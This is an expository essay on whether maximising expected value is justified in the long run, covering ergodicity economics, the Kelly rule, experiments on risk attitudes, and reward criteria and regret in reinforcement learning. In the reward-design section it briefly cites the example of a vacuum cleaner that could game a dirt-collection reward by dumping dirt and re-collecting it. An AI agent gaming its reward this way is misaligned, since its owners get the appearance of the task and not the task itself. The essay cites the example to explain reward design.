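An expected value is an average over possible outcomes, only one of which will occur. Someone who wins £1 if a coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise, has an expected gain of 50p, though she can't win 50p on a single toss. If she plays a thousand times, she will almost certainly win about 50p a game on average. This suggests that maximising expected utility can be defended as the best policy in the long run, without any axioms about preference. Whether this defence works depends on how the results of successive choices combine.

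### Many bets in a row

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers a bet that costs 40p and pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads, so its expected gain is 10p. A player who accepts it every time comes out ahead if more than 40 per cent of the tosses land heads. The chance that she does not come out ahead is 0.377 after 10 tosses, 0.028 after 100, and less than one in a million after 1,000.

This follows from the law of large numbers. Suppose the trials are independent and each has the same expected value μ. By the weak form, the probability that the average gain per trial lies within any chosen distance of μ approaches 1 as the number of trials grows. By the strong form, the average over a single endless sequence of trials converges to μ with probability 1. Someone who faces the same choice over and over is therefore almost certain to gain more in total by maximising expected gain than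 by repeatedly choosing an option with a lower expected gain.

Few people face the same choice over and over, but the long-run argument also applies when the choices differ in their outcomes, states and probabilities. If the states are independent, and the probabilities and utilities are not too extreme, maximising expected utility is still likely to produce the highest total utility over time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people choose a career or a spouse only a few times. The version for varied choices helps a little, since a life contains many decisions, but if one decision matters more than all the others together, the others can't average out its result. Trials may also depend on one another. If one course of antibiotics fails, the next is more likely to fail too, because resistant bacteria have had a chance to spread. The argument also requires that utilities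 add across trials. Winning $1 million on each of ten games of roulette isn't worth ten times as much as winning it once, because money has diminishing marginal utility.

Even when all the conditions hold, the long-run result is only highly probable. An endless run of tails has probability zero but is still possible, and after any finite number of trials there is some chance of a terrible total. How much weight to give that chance is the kind of question the expected-utility rule is meant to answer, so the long-run argument can't settle it without assuming something about risk.

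The economist Paul Samuelson made a related point in *Risk and Uncertainty*, published in 1963. A colleague had refused a coin-flip bet that would win him $200 or lose him $100, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. The hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and only about one chance in 2,300 of a loss. Repetition makes the average result per bet more predictable, but it also widens the range of possible totals, and the colleague could now lose $10,000. Samuelson proved that if an expected-utility maximiser would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way, he must refuse the hundred as well. Whatever happened in the first ninety-nine, he would rather skip the last one, so he prefers ninety-nine bets to a hundred. By the same reasoning he prefers ninety-eight to ninety-nine, and so on down to none.

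### The St Petersburg game

The law of large numbers also requires a finite expected value. In 1713 Nicolas Bernoulli proposed a game that has none. In the version in *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game*, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and if that happens on toss N, she receives 2ᴺ ducats. The probability of this is 1/2ᴺ, so each possible value of N contributes one ducat to the expected payout:

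½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum grows without limit, so someone who maximised expected money would give everything she owned to play once, even though the game pays 2 ducats half the time and more than 32 only one time in 32.

Playing the St. Petersburg game repeatedly doesn't show what it is worth, because the average payout never settles. Occasionally a long run of heads brings a prize far larger than all the earlier ones. The average tends to rise by about one ducat each time the number of games doubles, so it is around 10 ducats after a thousand games and 20 after a million.

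Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolas's cousin, answered the puzzle with his logarithmic utility. For a player with no other wealth, the game has the same expected utility as receiving 4 ducats for certain. But if the prizes grow fast enough, the expected utility becomes infinite again, and only an upper limit on utility rules out every such game. In the original game, a limit on the bank's funds is enough to make the expected payout finite. If the bank can pay at most 2³⁰ ducats, which is more than a billion, the expected payout is only 31 ducats.

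### When gains multiply

Many investments have a finite expected value and still violate the assumptions of the long-run argument, because each result changes what the investor can stake next. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes hypothetical startups that each have a one-in-five chance of repaying an investment tenfold and otherwise repay nothing, so on average each investment doubles the money invested.

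Suppose she receives £100,000 a year for ten years, invests it in a new startup each time, and sets any winnings aside. A single success gives her £1 million, as much as she would have had by saving everything, and her chance of at least one success is 89 per cent. Now suppose she receives only the first £100,000 and reinvests everything she has each year. She goes bankrupt unless all ten startups succeed, and the chance of that is about one in ten million. If they do, she has a thousand trillion pounds. Because of that one outcome, her expected wealth is 1,024 times what she started with.

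Peters and Adamou (2026) use a less extreme, now-standard example in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*. A gambler's wealth rises by 50 per cent if a fair coin lands heads and falls by 40 per cent if it lands tails. The average of the two growth factors is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so her expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round.

After two rounds, however, she has 2.25 times her original wealth if both tosses landed heads, 0.9 times if she got one of each in either order, and 0.36 times if both landed tails. The average of the four equally likely results is 1.1025, or 1.05², but in three of them she has lost money. Over a long series she will get about as many heads as tails, and each head and tail together multiply her wealth by 0.9, so her wealth will typically change by a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, a fall of about 5.1 per cent.

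After 100 rounds her mean wealth is about 131 times the original stake. Her median wealth, which she has an even chance of reaching, is about 0.005 times the stake. She needs at least 56 heads to be ahead, which has a probability of 14 per cent. After 1,000 rounds the probability of being ahead is about one in 7,000.

The mean is so high because of rare, very lucky outcomes. More than half of it comes from sequences with 71 or more heads, each of which multiplies the stake by over a million. Together, these sequences have a probability of about one in 60,000. Someone who simulated the gamble a thousand times would probably see none of them, and would get an average far below 131.

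### Ergodicity

A quantity is ergodic if its time average equals its ensemble average. The time average is taken along a single course of events over an increasingly long period, and the ensemble average is taken over all possible courses at one time. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of gas in a chamber. If the speed of the gas molecules is ergodic, the average speed of all the molecules at one moment equals the average speed of one molecule over a long time.

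The gambler's wealth is not ergodic, since the ensemble average rises by 5 per cent a round while almost every individual course eventually falls. But the change in the logarithm of her wealth is. If she gets H heads and T tails, her wealth is multiplied by

1.5ᴴ × 0.6ᵀ

and the logarithm of this is H × ln 1.5 + T × ln 0.6. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the law of large numbers applies to them. The average change per round converges to ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 = −0.053, which corresponds to the factor of 0.949. Percentages don't work in the same way: a gain of 50 per cent and a loss of 40 per cent average out at a gain of 5 per cent, but leave her 10 per cent poorer.

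Gamblers can receive the ensemble average by pooling their wealth, which a gambler on her own cannot do. If a very large number of them tossed separate coins and shared their total wealth equally after every round, each would grow richer by about 5 per cent a round.

### The Kelly rule

The gamble is a good one if she can choose how much to stake. Suppose she bets a fraction f of her wealth each round and keeps the rest safe. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f, so her long-run growth rate per round is

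g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1f − 0.2f²)

The expression in the last bracket is greatest when 0.1 − 0.4f = 0, so she should stake a quarter of her wealth. One head and one tail then multiply her wealth by 1.0125, which is growth of about 0.6 per cent a round.

| Share of wealth staked | Typical growth per round | Median wealth after 100 rounds | Mean wealth after 100 rounds |
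|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | +0.6% | 1.86 | 3.5 |
| Half | 0 | 1 | 11.8 |
| All | −5.1% | 0.005 | 131.5 |

Above one half, her wealth typically shrinks, although its mean keeps rising with every increase in the stake.

John Kelly, an associate of the information theorist Claude Shannon, published the general method in 1956. If a bet gains b per unit staked with probability p, and otherwise loses a, setting the derivative of the growth rate to zero gives

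f = [p × b − (1 − p) × a] / (a × b)

This is the expected gain divided by the product of the gain and the loss, which is how *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* gives the rule. For the coin it is 0.05/(0.5 × 0.4) = 0.25. For a double-or-nothing bet it reduces to 2p − 1, so a gambler with a 60 per cent chance of winning should stake a fifth of her wealth.

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, writes that the Kelly rule maximises median wealth and minimises the time needed to reach a distant target, but can require enormous bets when the short-term odds are very favourable. For example, a Kelly gambler with a 95 per cent chance of winning a double-or-nothing bet stakes 90 per cent of her wealth, and she loses that stake one time in twenty.

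### The case for maximising growth

The physicist Ole Peters and his colleagues think the coin gamble exposes a mistake at the foundation of decision theory. In their approach, ergodicity economics, an agent should maximise the growth of its wealth over time, because it will live through only one course of events. An average over all possible courses is useful to the agent only if it also describes what happens as time passes.

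The way wealth grows then determines how the agent should treat risk. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), Peters and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann first consider gains and losses whose size doesn't depend on the agent's wealth. These add up, so the average change in wealth over time equals its expected value, and the agent should maximise expected money. If gains and losses are proportional to wealth, the agent should maximise the expected logarithm of wealth instead.

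Peters and Adamou extend this to other kinds of growth. Their agent chooses one process over another if the probability that the first has produced the larger gain approaches one over time. They look for a function of wealth whose changes have the same distribution at every step, so that its average change over time equals its expected change. For processes that vary continuously, the function's slope at each level of wealth must be inversely proportional to the size of the random fluctuations at that level. If the fluctuations are proportional to wealth, the slope is 1/x and the function is the logarithm. If they are proportional to the square root of wealth, the function is the square root, which Gabriel Cramer proposed as a utility function in 1728. For some processes no suitable function exists.

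Where the function exists, the agent acts exactly like an expected-utility maximiser with that function as its utility. Bernoulli also arrived at the logarithm, but he took it as a fact about human wants, whereas Peters and Adamou derive it from the agent's circumstances. On their account, someone who lives on wages and has no savings should treat risk differently from an investor, even if the two have the same personality. Peters adds, in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, that Bernoulli can't have been reasoning about growth over time, because he also accepted Cramer's square-root utility.

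Peters and Adamou complain that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". They mean that a gambler whose utility equals her wealth will accept the all-in coin gamble every time and almost surely end up with close to nothing.

### What the coin gamble refutes

That gambler is maximising expected wealth, which expected-utility theory permits but has not required since Bernoulli. An agent with logarithmic utility declines the all-in gamble even if it is offered only once, because it changes her expected utility by ½ ln 0.9, which is negative. Cramer's square-root utility is less averse to risk, but an agent with it still narrowly declines, since the average of √1.5 and √0.6 is 0.9997, just below the 1 she gets by keeping her money. The example refutes maximising expected wealth as a rule for everyone, but not expected-utility theory. Both sides accept that a growth maximiser facing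 proportional gains behaves just like an expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility.

Someone who values every pound equally, up to any sum, will accept the gamble, and after 100 rounds she will very probably be poor. She may reply that she knew this and that a tiny chance of an immense fortune was worth it to her. One can doubt that anybody has such tastes, but if she does, accepting the gamble is not a mistake by her own standards. Peters and Adamou appeal to what happens with probability approaching one. Their argument therefore has the same problem as the original long-run argument, which is that an almost certain outcome need not be the only one that matters.

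The economist Quiggin, in *Ergodicity economics and rank-dependent utility*, connects the debate with theories that, like Buchak's rule, give an outcome more or less weight depending on where it ranks from worst to best. He remarks that anyone who repeatedly takes small risks of disaster will very probably suffer one, which may be a reason to give disasters extra weight.

### Objections to growth as the goal

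Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reject the charge that expected-utility theory confuses averages over time with averages over people. The theory ranks probability distributions over outcomes, and it can apply to a choice made only once. An agent can consider several possible outcomes without assuming that she will receive their average. The usual justifications for the theory, such as Savage's and von Neumann and Morgenstern's, don't involve either kind of average, so they don't require the two to be equal.

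Their counterexample is a choice between two three-round processes that start with $10,000. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, so it ends with a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999, and otherwise by 10 to the power of −200,000. B has a better than 99.9 per cent chance of ending with $10 million. Yet the average growth rate, measured in powers of ten per round, is −3 for A and about −19 for B. Someone who maximises growth must therefore choose A, which almost nobody would do.

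A defender of growth can reply that three rounds are not the long run, and that over several tens of thousands of rounds B's disaster would almost certainly strike often enough to leave B's owner poorer than A's. But by then either process would have left its owner with practically nothing, and people do make choices that last three rounds. The example counts equally against logarithmic utility, which also favours A. An expected-utility theorist can choose a different utility function, one that doesn't fall without limit as wealth approaches zero, but a growth maximiser has no such choice.

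Samuelson's older objection applies to long horizons as well. Samuelson (2011), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, a reprint of a 1971 paper, argues that having enough time doesn't give everybody a reason to adopt the logarithmic strategy, even though it almost surely overtakes any significantly different one in the end. For someone whose utility is a power of final wealth, the logarithmic strategy is suboptimal at every horizon, and it doesn't become a good approximation as the horizon lengthens.

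The coin gamble illustrates the point. If utility is the square root of final wealth, the rounds are independent and the same fraction is staked each time, then expected utility after n rounds is the one-round result multiplied by itself n times:

[½√(1 + 0.5f) + ½√(1 − 0.4f)]ⁿ

The bracket is largest when f is one half, whatever n is. At that stake, median wealth does not grow. A more cautious player, whose utility is −1 divided by wealth, should stake about an eighth, again for any number of rounds. Neither player has a reason to move towards a quarter just because the game is long.

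In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted 2011), Samuelson granted that a player who maximises the average logarithm of wealth will beat him with a probability that approaches one as the number of rounds grows, but he didn't share that player's tastes for risk. The square-root player has a 31 per cent chance of being ahead of the Kelly player after 100 rounds and about a 4 per cent chance after 1,000, but when she is ahead she may be very far ahead. Ziemba, who defends Kelly betting, accepts that Samuelson's points are correct in theory.

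These figures also show how long the long run can be. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* concludes that the logarithmic strategy can dominate after a moderate number of plays when risk is low, but may need a great many in business ventures and undiversified speculation. Peters and Adamou think that growth maximisers will dominate their environment over time because they accumulate more resources. Their argument may help predict which agents will be rich in the distant future, but it gives the square-root player no reason to change her goal.

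Maximising the growth of wealth also ignores what people use wealth for. Doctor and colleagues observe that people want to spend money throughout their lives, with more of it while raising children, and to avoid sharp temporary falls in income. Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, poses a problem of this kind as a test. An investor lives through youth, middle age and retirement, and must decide in the first two periods how much to consume and how to divide the rest between a risky and a safe asset. Economists can solve this problem once they specify a utility function, but Toda doubts that maximising growth gives any answer.

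Toda does find an answer for an investor who cares only about final wealth. If the risky asset has an expected return μ and volatility σ, and the safe one returns r, a growth maximiser puts a share (μ − r)/σ² of her wealth into the risky asset. An expected-utility maximiser puts in (μ − r)/(γσ²), where γ measures her aversion to risk and equals 1 for logarithmic utility. If the risky asset is expected to return 5 percentage points more than the safe one and has a volatility of 20 per cent, the growth maximiser borrows to invest 125 per cent of her wealth in it, while an expected-utility maximiser with a γ of 2.5 invests 50 per cent.

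The charge of pseudoscience rests mainly on Toda's view that the approach has produced few testable predictions. That view seems too harsh, since fixing γ at 1 makes the portfolio prediction easier to refute than one that leaves γ free. The approach also makes predictions about payments of a known amount at an uncertain time, which *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (Berman and Kirstein, 2021) examines. Suppose someone can have $100 after two years, or after either one year or three with equal probability. If she repeats the uncertain option indefinitely, she receives $100 every two years on average, so a growth maximiser is indifferent between the options when gains are additive. The standard theory of discounted utility predicts that people will prefer the uncertain option. Berman and Kirstein reanalyse earlier experiments in which many people preferred the certain date. They conclude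 that growth maximisation fits the evidence better than the standard theory does, though indifference doesn't explain a preference for certainty either.

### Do people adapt to the way wealth grows?

If people maximise the growth of their wealth over time, they should be neutral about risk when gambles add to or subtract from wealth, and have logarithmic utility when gambles multiply it. Meder and colleagues tested this on 18 people in Copenhagen, who started each of two days with 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155). In a brain scanner, participants first watched images and learned how each one changed their wealth. On one day, every image added or subtracted a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner. On the other, every image multiplied their wealth by a fixed factor, from about a half to about two. Each day they then made 312 choices between pairs of gambles, where each gamble gave an even chance of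 either of two images. They did not see the outcomes of their choices, but at the end of the day a computer applied ten of them, selected at random, to their wealth.

The researchers fitted each person's choices with utility functions that have a single parameter for risk aversion, which is 0 when utility rises in a straight line with wealth and 1 when utility is logarithmic. In the preprint, Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2019) put the most likely value at 0.15 when gains added to wealth and 1.15 when they multiplied it. Every participant was more averse to risk in the second condition, and the average increase was 1.00, as the growth theory predicts.

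A simpler count supports the shift but not the whole prediction. In 25 of the 312 choices, players with linear and logarithmic utility would have chosen differently. In those cases, participants made the logarithmic choice 72 per cent of the time when gains multiplied and 49 per cent of the time when gains added. If they had been neutral about risk when gains added, the second figure should have been well below half.

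Doctor and colleagues, who discussed an early version of the study, raised several objections. Multiplying is harder to judge than adding, so participants may have been avoiding unclear odds rather than applying a different utility function. Meder and colleagues also replaced any sequence that would have ended outside a fixed range of payouts, so gains did not purely add or purely multiply. The main objection was that they analysed each choice in isolation. Participants received only a final payout, so expected-utility theory should apply to that payout, not the steps leading to it.

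Meder and colleagues themselves pointed out that the two days also differed in which sequences they had discarded to keep wealth within limits while participants learned the images. They had discarded more sequences for rising too high when gains multiplied, and more for falling too low when gains added.

In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) ran a second test, with more mixed results. People became more averse to risk when gains multiplied, but only if they chose under time pressure.

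The largest test so far is *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026), which Peters co-authored. The team preregistered the design and analysis, recruited 68 people and analysed data from 58. They kept participants' wealth on the screen throughout and removed the earlier limits on what participants saw while learning. Each of the 160 choices per session changed participants' wealth immediately, and they were paid in proportion to their final total. All 58 were more risk-averse when gains multiplied than when they added. The group's most likely risk-aversion parameter was 0.10 when gains added and 1.06 when they multiplied. People who were relatively cautious in one condition tended to be so in the other (correlation 0.44), so personality also mattered, though much less than how gains combined.

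The new design addresses the complaints about hidden wealth and learning conditions, but it can't show that people outside the laboratory behave this way. Participants couldn't lose their own money, the experimenters intervened when wealth moved too far from its starting level, and the sample excluded people with training in finance or mathematics. A betting study by Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey, which Skjold and colleagues cite, offers some support from a different task. Players could bet any share of their money on a coin biased in their favour. The average bet was about 15 per cent, compared with 20 per cent under the Kelly rule, but individual bets varied widely.

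The objection about final payouts also remains. In Skjold and colleagues' expected-utility model, each person applies the same curve to in-game wealth at every step, whether gains add or multiply. They acknowledge that this is a specific interpretation of the theory, and their results are strong evidence against that interpretation. But someone with a single logarithmic utility for the final payout might change her choices between the two settings in much the same way. When gains multiply, her best choice in each round is the logarithmic one, however many rounds are left. When gains add and she expects to accumulate a large total, winning or losing 300 points early on makes only a small proportional difference to her final total. A logarithmic curve is almost straight over such a small range, so she would be nearly neutral about risk. To tell her apart from a growth maximiser, an experiment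 would have to vary the number of rounds still to play.

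## Total, discounted and average reward in judging an agent

One good result is weak evidence that an agent chooses well, because a bad policy can succeed by luck. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus 1 point for each time step the trip takes. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route takes 10, but on each trip there is a 1 per cent chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot, which then never earns anything again. A direct trip earns about 89 points on average, and a safe trip earns 80.

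A robot that always takes the direct route has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving its first 50 trips, and anyone who watched only those trips would probably conclude that it had the better policy. Its chance of surviving 1,000 trips is about one in 23,000. Which policy is better depends on how long the robot is supposed to work. The direct route has the higher expected total reward up to about 1,900 time steps, after which the safe route does.

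A fair score has to cover the agent's whole life. The usual method is to give a reward at each step and combine the rewards. The designer has to choose the reward carefully. *Intelligent Agents* warns that a vacuum cleaner rewarded for picking up dirt could dump it back on the floor and pick it up again, so it is better to reward a clean floor.

### Three ways to combine rewards

Write r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on for the rewards at successive steps. The total over a fixed horizon of n steps is

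r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

The discounted sum multiplies each reward by a further factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1:

r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …

The long-run average per step is the limit, as n grows, of

(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

If the rewards depend on chance, the policy's score is the expected value of whichever quantity the designer chose.

Total reward suits tasks with a known end, where the best action may depend on how much time is left. In an example from *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021), a basketball player should shoot from beyond half court only in the final seconds. If the task never ends, the total may be infinite, and comparing two infinite totals does not show which is better.

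Discounting keeps the sum finite. A reward of 1 at every step has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The discount factor γ can represent impatience, an interest rate or the risk that the task will stop. If each step has a probability of 1 − γ of being the last, the agent receives a reward t steps from now with probability γᵗ, so its expected total reward equals the discounted sum. Dewanto and Gallagher add that a constant factor may be inaccurate if the risk of stopping depends on what the agent does, as it does for the delivery robot.

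Average reward weights every step equally, but it does not always exist, as *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) notes. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 on each step for one step, then 0 for two steps, 1 for four, 0 for eight, and so on. Its running average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds.

The three criteria can disagree about simple choices. Suppose one policy earns 1 at every step, while another earns nothing for ten steps and then 2 at every step.

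| Criterion | 1 at every step | Nothing for ten steps, then 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total over 15 steps | 15 | 10 |
| Total over 30 steps | 30 | 40 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.95 | 20 | 23.9 |
| Long-run average | 1 | 2 |

The discounted sum is 1/(1 − γ) without waiting and 2γ¹⁰/(1 − γ) with waiting, so waiting is better only if γ¹⁰ is more than one half, which requires γ to exceed about 0.933. If the wait were a hundred steps, γ would have to exceed about 0.993. For any fixed discount factor, a long enough wait makes waiting the worse choice by discounted reward, although it always has the higher long-run average.

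Discounting can make it optimal never to finish a job. In an example from *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026), an agent can reach its goal in five steps that cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or put it off forever at a cost of 1 per step. Without discounting, reaching the goal has a total cost of 15, while the cost of putting it off is infinite. But if the discount factor γ is below about 0.916, putting it off has the lower discounted cost.

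### What the average hides

*Intelligent Agents* compares two vacuum cleaners that keep the floor equally clean on average. One works constantly but never very well, and the other alternates bursts of hard work with long breaks. In the two-square world, with a point per step for each clean square, the steady cleaner keeps one square clean and earns 1 per step. The energetic one repeatedly earns 2 per step for ten steps, then 0 for the next ten. Both average 1 per step. The textbook calls the choice between them a deep philosophical question and likens it to choosing between a reckless life of highs and lows and a safe but humdrum one.

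An owner who hates a filthy floor can change the reward so that one clean square is worth more than half as much as two. The steady cleaner then has the higher average reward. But one ten-step break still counts the same as ten one-step breaks. If the owner minds long breaks in particular, the reward has to depend on what happened earlier, or the owner has to assign utility to the whole course of events, as Russell and Subramanian do.

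The average also ignores any finite loss. If an agent loses a million points at the start and then earns 1 at every step, the loss averaged over n steps is a million divided by n, which approaches zero as n grows. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) makes the general point that the average ignores any return gathered in finite time. In a task that ends, such as a game of chess, every policy therefore has a long-run average of zero, whether it wins or loses.

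One remedy is to use a second criterion to break ties. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, define a policy's bias as the total amount by which its rewards exceed or fall short of its own long-run average g:

(r₁ − g) + (r₂ − g) + (r₃ − g) + …

A bias-optimal policy has the highest bias among the policies with the highest average reward. The agent that lost a million points has a bias a million lower than an otherwise identical agent that avoided the loss, so it ranks lower despite having the same average.

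If the rewards repeat in a cycle, this running total never settles, and the bias is its long-run average. For the steady cleaner it is 0. For an energetic cleaner that begins by working, the running total rises to 10 and falls back to 0, so the bias is 5. If the same cleaner begins with a break, the bias is −5. Bias therefore breaks the tie between the cleaners, but it does so by whether the work or the break comes first, which has little to do with the owner's worry.

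Two policies can also have the same bias. Suppose one earns 2 immediately, the other earns 1 immediately and 1 at the next step, and neither earns anything afterwards. Both have an average of 0 and a bias of 2. A stricter standard, named after the statistician David Blackwell, separates them. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it has the highest discounted sum for every discount factor γ between some threshold and 1. Taking the 2 immediately is Blackwell-optimal because 2 is greater than 1 + γ whenever γ is less than 1.

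Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite Markov decision process has such a policy, and Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the proof. If two policies each fix one action for each condition, the difference between their discounted sums is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so it is zero either for every γ or for only finitely many. There are finitely many such policies, so their ranking stops changing beyond some γ below 1. Whichever policy is best just above that value stays best as γ approaches 1. It also has the highest average, and the highest bias among policies with that average.

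A learner who doesn't know the environment can't easily apply these tie-breakers, because no amount of data can establish an exact tie. If one policy averages 2 and another averages 2 + θ, an early bonus matters only if θ is exactly 0. Boone and Tuynman nevertheless construct an algorithm whose probability of recommending the wrong policy shrinks to zero. But the algorithm can certify its recommendation in finite time only when a single policy satisfies the standard equations for optimality.

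*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this tie-breaker to models that write out their reasoning. Among policies that are equally likely to be correct, discounting favours those with the shortest answers.

### The dispute over discounting

Managing a warehouse's stock and cooling a data centre are continuing tasks, with no natural end. Researchers usually discount the rewards in such tasks, even if nobody cares less about later rewards. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argued in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that this is a conceptual mistake.

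A policy is usually called optimal if, from every state of the world, its discounted sum of rewards is at least as high as any other policy's. Such a policy exists if the agent can store a separate action for every state. In large problems, the agent must use a compact rule, such as a neural network, that can't represent every policy. One such rule may then do better than another from some states and worse from others, so neither is optimal by this definition.

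To choose between them, one has to decide how much each condition matters. Naik and colleagues reject giving all the weight to the starting condition, because a long-lived agent may never return to it. They prefer to weight each condition by the share of time the agent spends in it. But then the discount factor makes no difference. If the first condition is drawn according to those shares, the expected reward at every step is the policy's average, g, and the discounted sum is

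g + γ × g + γ² × g + … = g / (1 − γ)

The policy with the highest average has the highest score whatever γ is, so they recommend maximising the average directly.

This is a good argument against treating the discount factor as a harmless technicality. Common algorithms choose the action with the highest discounted value in each condition, so changing γ can change the policy they learn. The argument is less convincing as a case that discounting provides no objective, because an agent has a starting point, and the discounted sum of rewards from there ranks all policies, including those a neural network can represent. This ranking is the right one if the agent's owner cares less about later rewards or the task may stop at any time.

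Discounting also has practical advantages. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that its theory holds regardless of how the states of the world are connected, while methods that maximise average reward must know or assume something about those connections. But they find that a high discount factor slows learning and a low one can lead to a poor policy.

*Reward Centering* (2024) offers a compromise that treats the discount factor, γ, as a setting of the algorithm rather than part of the problem. When the average reward is 1, the discounted value of every condition includes a common amount of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999. The differences between conditions, which determine the choice of action, are small by comparison. Subtracting the average of the rewards seen so far from each reward removes most of the common amount. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement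 Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that a version of this method raised the reward per step in tests on simulated robots and Atari games.

Methods that maximise average reward directly go back to Schwartz's R-learning of 1993. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) describes R-learning as judging each reward by how far it exceeds the policy's average. These methods still have less theory behind them than discounted methods. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) argues that guarantees borrowed from discounted problems can fail for average reward, and develops new ones for one family of algorithms. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports significant recent progress in the area but considers many fundamental statistical questions open.

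### Regret

All these criteria score a policy in a given environment, but a learner starts without knowing which environment it is in, so it can't be expected to play perfectly from the first step. Regret measures how much reward it loses as a result. It is the expected total reward of the best policy for the actual environment over n steps, minus the learner's own expected total. If regret grows more slowly than n, the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero, and theorists count the learner as successful.

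Learners can achieve this in a communicating environment, where some policy leads from any condition to any other. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the best-known example, an algorithm called UCRL2. It keeps track of how wrong its estimates might plausibly be and acts on an optimistic reading of them. Its regret, according to Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020), in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, is at most of the order of

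D × S × √(A × n)

where S is the number of conditions and A the number of actions. D, the diameter, is the expected number of steps needed to travel between the two conditions that are hardest to connect. Over a hundred times as many steps, this bound grows only tenfold, so the shortfall per step falls to a tenth. Fruit and colleagues proved a tighter bound for a refined version, but it too depends on the diameter, which measures how long it can take to recover from a mistake. If some mistake is permanent, the diameter is infinite and the bound is worthless.

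### Two unmarked doors

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the problem with a choice they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent faces two unmarked doors that lock behind anyone who enters. One leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other to no reward, also forever.

Let q be the probability that the agent opens the left door. Its regret after n steps is (1 − q) × n if the left door is the good one, and q × n if the right door is. These add up to n, so the regret is at least n/2 in at least one of the two cases. No learning method can avoid this, because the agent can find out what is behind a door only by going through it.

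An agent with a prior can still make a rational choice. If it is 90 per cent confident that the left door is the good one, it should open that door. An agent with the opposite prior should open the right door, and one of the two will be stuck behind the bad door. Suppose the agent can also stay in the corridor for a reward of 0.7 at every step. If it thinks the doors are equally likely to be good, it should stay, since either door offers only 0.5 per step on average. Its regret then grows by 0.3 at every step, whichever door is good, even though it has maximised expected utility.

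A bad prior can do more lasting damage. An agent convinced that both doors lead to ruin will stay in the corridor and never learn that it was wrong. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) cite a general result that a particularly bad prior can make a Bayesian agent such as AIXI follow any policy, however poor, as long as the policy yields some reward.

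To guarantee low regret, one therefore has to assume something that rules the doors out or gives the agent information about them. According to Plaut and colleagues, most work assumes that every error is recoverable, for example because someone periodically resets the agent. A smaller body of work gives the agent enough prior knowledge to avoid disaster. They propose a mentor who demonstrates what to do when asked. They prove that an agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations can perform nearly as well as the mentor, with both its average regret and its rate of asking tending to zero. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. They also measure regret against the mentor, so an agent with a poor mentor may do no better than that mentor.

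### Making the best of one's situation

A weaker standard requires only that the agent eventually behave as well as possible from wherever it is. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions, both based on discounted reward. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent's expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position, in every environment of a given class. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent need only do this on average over time, so it may go on making mistakes if they become rare enough.

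Even this standard is hard to meet. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy without randomness is strongly optimal in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. Suppose that "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives none. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row. But in another environment that looks the same to this agent, a long enough run of "down" would unlock a reward of 1 forever, and the agent never tries a run that long. Weakly optimal agents exist for ordinary discounting, but no computer could run one exactly.

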